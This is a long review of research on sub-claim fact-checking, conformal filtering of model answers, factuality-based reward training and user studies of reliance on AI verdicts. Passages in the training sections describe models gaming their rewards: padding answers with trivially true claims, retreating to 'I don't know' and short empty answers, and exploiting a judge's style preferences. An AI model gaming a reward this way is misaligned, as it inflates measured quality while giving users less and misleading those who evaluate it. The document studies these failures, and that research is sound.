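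One tweet reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. It was split into four sub-claims, about the crash, the number of people, the place and the route. The annotators marked the number false because an article counted 144 passengers and six crew, and marked the other three true. The overall label is still "true" because the tweet got the important parts right early on. A rule requiring every sub-claim to be true would have rejected the tweet, so the researchers had a language model, Qwen3-14B, weigh the sub-claims and choose the overall label.

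The experiments presented the evidence in two ways. With repeated evidence, the full set of article excerpts appears after every sub-claim. With aligned evidence, each sub-claim appears with only the sentences that annotators highlighted for it. For example, the sub-claim about the number of people is paired with the sentence about 144 passengers and six crew. The experiments also varied whether Qwen3-14B was given the annotators' labels, model-predicted labels, or no labels.

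| Claim and evidence | Sub-claim labels | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | None | 0.564 | 60.7% |
| Split, repeated evidence | Correct | 0.587 | 61.2% |
| Split, aligned evidence | Correct | 0.627 | 65.6% |
| Split, repeated evidence | None | 0.581 | 62.6% |
| Split, aligned evidence | None | 0.549 | 62.2% |
| Split, repeated evidence | Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 44.1% |
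| Split, aligned evidence | Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 64.3% |

The best score, 0.627, is an upper bound because Qwen3-14B was given the correct verdicts on all the sub-claims and only had to combine them. It was also given the aligned sentences, which people had chosen to justify those verdicts. A working checker has neither the verdicts nor these sentences. Even with this help, macro-F1 rose by only 0.063 over the whole-claim check, which is a little surprising. Deciding how much a wrong detail matters seems to be hard in itself.

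Alignment alone didn't produce the gain either. Without labels, aligned evidence scored 0.549, below both the whole claim (0.564) and repeated evidence (0.581). Balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the whole-claim figure with both kinds of evidence, so splitting without labels probably made little difference on these rumors. Akhter and colleagues think the model combines the fine-grained pieces poorly without the labels.

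Alignment mattered most when the labels were unreliable. With predicted labels, macro-F1 was 0.596 with aligned evidence but only 0.434 with repeated evidence, far below the whole-claim check. This is probably because aligned evidence makes a wrong label easier to notice. If the crash in southern France is labeled false, but the sentence next to the label reports that the plane came down there, the model can override the label. That is much harder when the relevant sentence is somewhere in several paragraphs of news, repeated four times.

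The runs with predicted labels apparently used only the test portion of the data, which has 240 sub-claims, so 0.596 isn't directly comparable with the whole-claim score of 0.564. The runs still relied on evidence that people had selected rather than on a retrieval system, so they show only how much a very good retrieval system might help.

Two other datasets had no sub-claim labels or aligned evidence, so the researchers could test only splitting with repeated evidence. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. The same setup had done slightly better than the whole-claim check on the rumors, so it doesn't always lower the score. MMM-Fact has six to ten sources per claim, and repeating them all after every sub-claim makes the prompt very long, which may explain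 part of the drop.

### Why abstaining can do less damage than guessing

When the evidence for a sub-claim is missing or unclear, a verifier can guess or abstain by answering "unverified". Suppose it is unsure about one part in five, independently for each part, and is always right about the others. If it guesses by flipping a coin, it wrongly rejects 10% of true parts. Under the all-must-hold rule, it then rejects a true four-part claim 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If it abstains, it never rejects a true claim, but it leaves at least one part unverified in 59% of true four-part claims (1 − 0.8⁴).

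Abstaining also has a drawback with false parts, because it catches fewer of them outright. The guessing verifier calls a false part true 10% of the time, while the abstaining one leaves it open 20% of the time. But an open part can prompt another search or a question to a person, whereas a wrong label looks just like a right one, and the next step will usually build on it.

Akhter and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing Qwen3-14B with a much smaller graph neural network that they had trained on links between tweets and articles. The table shows how each model labeled the test sub-claims.

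| | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "unverified" | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| Correct when it committed on a sub-claim with a definite answer | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Share of false sub-claims it caught | 31.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of its "false" labels that were correct | 27.6% | 15.4% |
| Macro-F1 on sub-claims | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Macro-F1 on whole claims, using its labels and aligned evidence | 0.596 | 0.584 |

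The graph network was much worse at labeling sub-claims, but its labels led to almost the same verdicts on whole claims. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the network rarely labeling sub-claims "false", which meant it made fewer wrong "false" labels. Nearly three quarters of Qwen3-14B's "false" labels were wrong, and each wrong label could turn the overall verdict against a true claim.

This evidence is indirect. The cautious model scored slightly lower, and its score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12) that the two models' scores are indistinguishable. It also missed nearly every false sub-claim, which would make it a poor fact-checker even if it did little damage. The two models also differ in much more than how readily they abstain. A cleaner test would use a single verifier and change only how confident it must be before it answers.

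## Using sub-claim verdicts to filter answers and train models

A system that scores every sub-claim can delete the doubtful parts of an answer and keep the rest, whereas a system with one label for the whole answer has to keep all of it or none. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, gave this kind of filtering a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a target, such as 80%, and at least that share of the filtered answers will contain no errors.

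### How conformal filtering sets its threshold

The method, called conformal factuality, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into sub-claims.
2. The system scores each sub-claim. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of them that contain the sub-claim.
3. People label the sub-claims in a set of example answers. For each example, the system finds the lowest threshold at which everything it keeps is true.
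4. The system picks a threshold that is high enough for the target share of the examples.
5. In each new answer, it deletes every sub-claim that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 merges the others into a text.

In the researchers' example, an answer states that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and that he was the 16th president. If the Idaho claim appears in one of the five extra answers and the presidency claim appears in all five, any threshold above one removes the false claim and keeps the true one.

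With n labeled examples and an accepted error rate α, the system sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and uses number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine examples and a target of 80% (α = 0.2), it uses the eighth. The threshold that a new answer needs is unknown, but if the answer comes from the same source as the examples, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore falls in the first eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the filter removes every error.

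The argument depends on the new questions resembling the labeled ones. Formally, the labeled examples and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A threshold set on questions about famous people therefore has no guarantee for questions about obscure people. Even when the questions are similar, the guarantee is an average over all of them, so 95% on one topic and 65% on another would satisfy an 80% target. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a later method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of questions.

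The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the filter would then have to delete far more true statements to remove the false ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which compares scoring methods for answers based on retrieved documents, likewise finds that the filter's effectiveness depends critically on the scores.

### How much text the filter removes

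Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without any error from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the sub-claims. Most biographies lost about half of their content, rather than the hard ones being deleted entirely. For questions that people had typed into Google, a gain of about 15 points required removing a quarter of the sub-claims. For math problems, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth.

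One filtered biography still describes Michael Valpy as a Canadian journalist at *The Globe and Mail* but omits his birth date and award nominations. Another answer originally listed four people called John Estes, but filtering removed all except the blues singer. Everything left is true, but the reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the filter to systems that search up to three times, using what they find to write the next query. They tested two models on three sets of 60 questions. They used half of each set to choose the threshold and the other half to test it, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and question set.

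| Target | Answers with no unsupported claim | Claims kept | Answers with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.6–76.0% | all | all |
| 90% | 88.7–91.3% | 19.7–60.3% | 32.0–78.0% |
| 95% | 95.8–97.2% | 4.4–31.1% | 9.7–51.4% |

An empty answer contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as a success. With GPT-4o-mini on the Google questions, most of the apparent reliability came from empty answers. Filtering to the 95% target left text in fewer than one in ten answers, and only 72% of those were fully supported.

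A 95% target is very demanding with so few labels. For 30 examples, the formula gives the 30th threshold out of 30, so the single worst example determines how much is removed from every other answer. At an 80% target, the filter kept 45% to 83% of claims, which is closer to what Mohri and Hashimoto found. The repeated searches probably don't explain the heavy losses at 95%, since with Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the filter kept 8% of claims after several searches and 11% after a single search.

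The scores were also crude because they measured how similar a claim and the question were to a retrieved document, and a wrong date may hardly change that similarity. Finally, the model that wrote the answers also labeled their claims, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model's labels, which may be wrong.

Deleting individual claims also causes a problem when claims depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging each claim separately suits biographies but not chains of reasoning. If the filter deletes the third step of an argument, the fourth may be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. A variant called coherent factuality preserves these dependencies, but it requires knowing what they are. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling answers whose claims score well together.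 It reports that this gives more useful answers than filtering afterwards, especially when the claims depend heavily on each other.

### Training on the share of supported claims

Filtering leaves the model unchanged, so it will make the same mistakes next time. Reinforcement learning can change the model, using rewards based on sub-claim verdicts. In the usual setup, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

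A graded reward gives partial credit, usually based on the share of claims that evidence supports. VeriScore is a common way to compute this reward, using evidence from web searches.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. Checking one answer with VeriScore originally took about two minutes, too slow for training, so they ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support, their reward is

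F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively.

The researchers switched the terms on and off. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's, averaged over six sets of prompts.

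| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the highest precision wrote the least popular answers. In an early experiment, a model that had little information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes answered a question about him with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a few points but made the answers better than the original model's. The main result is therefore a gain of 23.1 points in precision, with more detail and no loss of helpfulness. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the test scores, though with different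 underlying models, and no human checked the results.

### Rewarding only answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give no partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their program retrieves passages related to the answer, and a language model compares the whole answer with them in one step. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This resembles the all-must-hold rule but doesn't split the answer into sub-claims. The program processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

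They trained two Qwen3 models with each kind of reward, adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The table shows results for the larger one, Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate how much people would like the answers.

| | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
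| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward's advantage comes almost entirely from biographies, where 45.8% of claims were incorrect with the binary reward and 51.7% with VeriScore. The two were practically tied on the other set of long answers. The gap in AlpacaEval scores is much larger, at nearly 12 points.

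The model trained with the binary reward also wrote less. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5. On short questions, the model learned to respond with "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so receives the full reward. It declined to answer 55% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

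### Why the graded reward invites padding

Suppose an answer has six supported claims and two false ones. Its score on the precision term used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is 6/9, or about 0.67. Deleting both errors raises the score to 6/7, or 0.86. Leaving them in and adding ten obviously true claims raises it almost as much, to 16/19, or 0.84. Under a binary reward, adding true claims doesn't raise the score while the errors remain, and each added claim risks introducing another error.

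Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore added correct but irrelevant information and replaced details with trivially true general statements. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in factual precision. The binary reward can also be exploited, because a very short answer rarely contradicts anything. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the trained model wrote brief, uninformative answers.

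Besides giving partial credit, VeriScore differs from the binary reward in two ways. It splits the answer into claims, and it counts a claim as wrong when the evidence merely fails to support it, whereas the binary reward requires a contradiction. The researchers also tested three intermediate rewards.

| Reward | Splits the answer? | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Yes | Share of supported claims | Padding and vague statements |
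| VeriScore with a cutoff | Yes | Whether the score reaches 0.5 | Answer quality still fell |
| Contradictions only | Yes | Share of claims not contradicted | True but less relevant statements |
| Rating | No | Factual accuracy from 0 to 10 | Model exploited the judge's taste in style |
| Binary | No | Whether anything is contradicted | Quality held up |

So a yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself, and neither is counting only contradictions or reading the answer whole. The missing test is to split the answer, check each claim for contradictions and give a reward of 1 only if there are none. The cutoff version doesn't replace this test, since an answer could pass with half of its claims unsupported. Without the missing test, it is hard to know whether avoiding the split helped, apart from saving time.

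The graded baseline, as described, also lacked a relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that rewarding precision alone makes answers less helpful and that adding a relevance term corrects this. So the fall in AlpacaEval scores is good evidence against a reward that only counts supported claims, but weaker evidence against graded rewards in general.

The evaluation still split the long answers into claims, using GPT-4.1 to extract them and a smaller model to check whether passages supported each one. This standard is stricter than the binary reward used in training, which makes the result more convincing. A model could have learned to invent details that no document mentions, but the evaluation would have counted those as errors.

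### Penalizing only the wrong words

Like the all-must-hold rule, a binary reward doesn't reflect how many errors an answer contains. It can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If the model writes eight answers to a prompt and each has a 5% chance of being error-free, all eight will fail 66% of the time. When that happens, no answer scores above average, so training on that prompt changes nothing. Li and Ng (2025) make a similar argument mathematically in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. Their remedy is to check each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence, so a supported sentence gets credit even in an answer that scored badly overall.

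*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalizes errors at the level of single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. In a sample of answers to financial questions, they found that only 2.8% of tokens on average were responsible for errors. Their method extracts claims, checks each against the supplied documents and finds the smallest wrong part. If an answer states that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024 and only the figure is wrong, BALTO penalizes "11.4%" but not the rest of the claim.

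Each wrong token gets −1. Each token in a supported claim gets N⁻/N⁺, the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of supported ones. With four wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05, so the total credit equals the total penalty. An answer without errors gets no credit, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts.

The next table compares BALTO with other rewards on Qwen3-8B. RAGTruth contains varied tasks based on supplied documents, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions. "Information kept" is measured relative to the original model's answers.

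| Reward | RAGTruth: answers without errors | RAGTruth: information kept | FinLLM-Eval: answers without errors | FinLLM-Eval: information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | reference | 34.6% | reference |
| Binary | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Graded | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| By sentence (Li and Ng) | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

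Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the two measures to get a combined score. BALTO scored higher than every other training method in all six combinations of model and dataset, beating the runner-up by an average of 2.7 points. Precise targeting seems to matter, because penalizing the whole claim instead of the wrong part lowered the score on FinLLM-Eval from 53.6 to 38.6. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, the untrained model beat every trained version on two of the three datasets. On FinLLM-Eval, the untrained model scored 57.1 and BALTO scored 37.3, because training removed so much information.

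### Graded and binary rewards in later comparisons

In BALTO's results, the graded reward also had a higher combined score than the binary one in five of the six combinations, reversing the earlier ranking. The binary reward may have done worse here because it came from the same claim checks as BALTO, which treat unsupported claims as errors, so a model could lose the entire reward for any detail that the documents don't mention. The published training formula also has no penalty for drifting from the original model, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a weak penalty leads to short answers.

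A separate language model judged each method's answers against BALTO's on two of the datasets. In three of four comparisons, the binary-trained model beat BALTO more often than the graded one did. So even within this study, the ranking depends on whether the measure is the amount of information kept or the judge's preference.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the VeriScore reward with the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues more directly. The table shows average scores on five sets of prompts. The score combines factual precision with whether the answer contains as many correct claims as expected for the topic.

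| Model | No factuality training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward made a real difference on the two smaller Qwen models. The score resembles what the VeriScore reward trains for and doesn't measure relevance, so it can't show whether the binary reward better preserves the quality of the answers.

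Luo and colleagues' own method combines filtering with training. It splits each step of a model's reasoning into claims and labels the step reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that evidence supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only information from the reliable steps. The model learns from these examples to label its own steps and leave out the unreliable ones. The method uses the sub-claim verdicts to build training examples, not to score the model's answers as it trains, so the model has no score to inflate.

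### When the verdicts themselves are wrong

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. On a common test, no method substantially improved on the untrained model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward produced one small but statistically significant gain, from 0.325 to 0.342, on a biography score that ignored irrelevant claims. But the reproduction used a tenth of the published training and adjusted only a small add-on to the model, so the full method could still have a larger effect.

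Amatya and colleagues also found that this reward rises as an answer includes more true but irrelevant claims, despite the relevance term. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, no more than with the other methods that wrote long answers, so there is little sign that this model learned to pad its answers for a higher reward.

A more basic difficulty appeared when two of the researchers checked VeriScore against 300 claims they had labeled by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so roughly a third of its rejections were claims that people considered supported. These errors make a model look somewhat worse than it is when VeriScore is used as a test score, and when it is used as a reward, they teach the model to avoid true statements that are hard to find evidence for.

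BALTO's checker has a milder form of the same problem. People agreed that 81% of the claims it marked wrong were wrong. In an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, treating 20% of the correct tokens as wrong lowered the combined score on FinLLM-Eval from 53.6 to 33.2, whereas missing 20% of the wrong tokens lowered it only to 48.7. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because correct tokens are far more common, so the first change corrupted many more labels. Still, a checker's rejections probably need to be more reliable when they are used for training than when they only flag claims for a person to review.

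## Whether part-by-part verdicts help the people who read them

A list of sub-claim verdicts could help readers make better decisions, or the same decisions faster. It could also change how much they trust the system and how often they follow it when it is wrong. These outcomes don't always change together. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians were significantly more confident in their diagnoses with an AI assistant than without one, but not significantly more accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both effects from the same tool.

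Most user studies compare people who get an explanation with people who don't, or one kind of explanation with another. They don't vary how finely the system splits a text, so they can't show whether several small verdicts are better for readers than a single one.

### One verdict compared with three

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether part-by-part verdicts help readers in a preregistered experiment with 233 people. Participants judged ten claims, each with three sub-claims. One claim covered who first described the moth *Teldenia strigosa*, where it lives and how long its forewings are. Participants first reached their own verdict from Wikipedia passages. They then saw the verdict of ProgramFC, the step-by-step checker described earlier, and could change their own. ProgramFC was right about seven claims and wrong about three, including the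 one about the moth.

| Group | How participants checked the claim | What they saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole | The AI's overall verdict |
| 2 | Whole | The overall verdict and the AI's verdict on each sub-claim |
| 3 | One sub-claim at a time | Same as group 2 |
| 4 | One sub-claim at a time, rating how useful each passage was | Same as group 2 |

The people who checked claims whole got the same passages on a single page, so the evidence didn't differ between groups.

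Checking part by part did not improve people's final decisions overall, nor did it make them better at knowing when to follow the AI. It helped only when the AI's advice was misleading, because people who judged the sub-claims accurately could see where the AI had gone wrong. But people who worked part by part relied on the AI less overall, so they sometimes rejected good advice. Splitting seems to make people stricter, much as it does with automatic verifiers. With seven correct AI verdicts for every three wrong ones, a loss of just over four points on the correct ones cancels a ten-point improvement on the wrong ones.

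The evidence for this benefit comes from only three claims for which the advice was wrong. He et al. also kept only claims that the decomposer had split correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with bad splits. And the people who benefited had checked each sub-claim themselves, which takes more effort than reading a list of finished verdicts.

### Trust rose in one trial and fell in another

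*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect on trust. In this randomized trial, 356 clinicians each gave 21 trust ratings, 7,476 in total, to AI recommendations for treating cancer. The trial compared more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation with atomic fact-checking, which split the recommendation into claims and linked each to the guideline it came from.

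With atomic fact-checking, the share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size was 0.94 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 usually counts as large, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for traditional explanations over the same baseline. This increase in trust doesn't mean that treatment decisions improved. The trial varied granularity but also added a check and a guideline link for each claim, so the splitting may account for only part of the effect.

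Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, found the opposite effect on trust. They asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, using a chatbot that answered questions about four source papers. For one draft, participants could click a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source text. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split the answer into claims and matched them with claims in the papers. It also showed which claims had no support and listed relevant points the answer had left out.

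Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (d = 0.44), but they were just as confident in their edits and changed the drafts about as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious without acting on that caution. That is plausible, but they measured reliance by how much of the text people changed, and correcting one wrong number changes only a few characters. The sample is also small, since 12 of the 38 people who finished the study gave unusable data, in some cases because the system was slow.

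The two displays may have moved trust in opposite directions because they drew attention to different things. A guideline link gives a clinician a reason to accept a recommendation, while PaperTrail's red cards highlighted points that had been omitted. The baselines also differed, since PaperTrail was compared with a display that already let people check the source. Neither change is good in itself, because people should trust a system more when it is reliable and less when it isn't, and average trust doesn't show whether they did.

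### Whether the medical verdicts deserve more trust

Six of the researchers behind the clinician trial also helped test how accurate such verdicts are. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o split medical answers into a median of seven facts each, check each fact against clinical guidelines and rewrite the false ones. Medical experts then judged the results. The study tests the system readers would rely on, but not its effect on them.

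| Questions | Incorrect facts caught | "False" verdicts that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the system) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumor board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which probably refers to the 78% on the tuning questions. On the other three sets, the system missed about half of the incorrect facts. Most of the facts it passed were still correct because errors were rare. But a clinician who rechecked only the flagged facts would miss about half of the errors, and rechecking everything would save no time. Dey and Collomosse showed that a cited passage may not justify the verdict, so a link to a guideline doesn't solve this either.

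The corrections may help readers more than the verdicts do. The corrections improved half of the tumor board answers, and readers would get that benefit without looking at any verdicts.

### Faster checking can hide errors

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. People with limited time then judged whether each answer was correct. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. With highlights, people judged 84.5% of correct answers correctly but only 54.8% of incorrect ones, barely better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that highlights help people recognize correct answers but tend to fool them when the answer is wrong.

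Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. At these rates, if more than about 78% of its answers are correct, a reader who accepted every answer would be right more often than one who used the highlights. But accepting every answer would catch no errors, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to the highlights' value.

The experiment varied whether highlights were present, not the number of verdicts. A highlight shows that a fact appears in the question, but the reasoning built on that fact may be wrong. Sub-claims with links to their sources could mislead in a similar way if readers take a link as proof.

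*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three ways of checking an AI-generated answer against a document. Participants had the full PDF alone, a few retrieved passages, or an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking faster than the PDF alone, and people stayed confident. But the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complex ones. This study also varied the kind of help rather than how finely the answers were broken down.

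### What readers do with evidence and explanations

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI system gave a verdict and a certainty score for each claim, and participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI's verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

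One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third got only a sentence restating the verdict and score. The experiment therefore tested types of explanation, and each claim had one overall verdict.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
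| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions based at least partly on evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. They also had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system. All three groups made the right choice, either using a correct verdict or declining a wrong one, 68% to 70% of the time. The researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so verdict explanations could still slightly increase over-reliance.

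All but three participants opened some of the evidence, and participants cited evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on only 10% to 28% of links to outside sources. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably explains much of the difference, although participants also knew that their task was to evaluate the AI. People who got an explanation opened fewer documents, so explanations partly replaced the evidence. Relying on an explanation saves effort when it is accurate but is risky when it repeats the system's mistake.

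The results on trust are harder to interpret. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and to follow the AI more often (0.43 across all participants). Yet the paper reports a negative correlation between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups. The overall and within-group correlations can hardly both be right, because the groups barely differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI, so there may be a sign error.

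### Mental load

There is a fairly strong case that many small verdicts overload readers, at least when they have to work through all of them. Group 4 in He and colleagues' experiment had to judge 30 sub-claims and rate 90 passages, three for each sub-claim. The ratings were meant to make people read more carefully, but final decisions and reliance got worse. He and colleagues blamed the mental effort, based on their workload survey.

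PaperTrail's users liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered and harder to use. The interface already let them collapse or remove cards, so the option to hide details doesn't fully solve the problem. Users had a target of about 20 minutes per draft, and people with more time might make better use of the detail.

Small pieces of information can also be too trivial to help. Warren and colleagues' experiment included the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The verdict explanation traced the claim to a misrepresented quote that had applied only to badly placed windmills. The uncertainty explanation instead listed matching phrases, such as "expended to" and "invested in building". That match is accurate but barely helps a reader judge the claim. Some participants found such explanations confusing,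 though on average people rated both kinds about equally helpful.

However, three sub-claims per claim were manageable and helped people notice bad advice, and highlights saved time. The load probably depends more on how many verdicts readers have to act on than on how many the system produces. None of these experiments tested a list of 30 verdicts, which a long chatbot answer can require. Showing only the rejected sub-claims would shorten such a list but hide any errors the verifier missed.

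### False authority

A neat list of checked facts may also look more reliable than it is, and even trained readers can follow bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who got suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that showing physicians the system's reasoning raised their trust but did not stop them relying too much on incorrect output. Neither study compared part-by-part verdicts with a single label.

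Expertise seems to offer some protection. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that experienced primary care physicians coped much better with the AI's mistakes. An expert can test an explanation against what they already know. For someone with less experience, Xu argues, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Similarly, Warren and colleagues' participants didn't know where the evidence came from, and some treated statistics as a sign of a reputable source. Readers might therefore trust a sub-claim more than they should when it has a precise figure beside it.

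The best evidence against the worry comes from He and colleagues' experiment, in which people who checked claims part by part were better at resisting misleading advice. But everyone in that experiment reached their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Xu describes work in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and most products would show sub-claim verdicts first too. A display that asks for the reader's judgment before showing its own might keep more of the benefit, but readers would lose the time it was supposed to save.

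### What professional fact-checkers need

Professional fact-checkers have to do more than label claims. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research showing that they have to judge how reliable a source is, make sense of conflicting evidence, and know where the uncertainty comes from so they can decide what to investigate next. Warren and colleagues also cite work with practitioners who want to understand how a system reached its verdict.

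Splitting a claim can meet part of this need, because "not enough evidence" on one sub-claim gives a fact-checker something specific to look into. But a list of true and false labels doesn't show that two sources disagree, or that one of them is a press release. An overall verdict with a good explanation of the conflict could be more useful than ten labels with no explanation.

Sun and colleagues built a system called CLUE, which explains a model's uncertainty about a claim using the phrases on which the claim and its sources agree or conflict. Human raters judged these explanations more helpful and informative than ones from a prompt without the selected phrases. However, in an experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations produced with the same method didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. The participants were crowdworkers who had five minutes per claim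 and no information about the sources. The explanations might be more useful to professional fact-checkers, who could follow up on a conflict by phoning a source.

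## What it costs and how it is used in practice

Checking a text part by part multiplies the number of checks. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues count 26 to 41 atomic facts in biographies of only 110 to 150 words. Checking all of a biography's facts against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. A verifier that gives the whole biography a single label needs five, or one if all the documents fit in a single prompt. The part-by-part verifier also processes every document 26 to 41 times instead of once.

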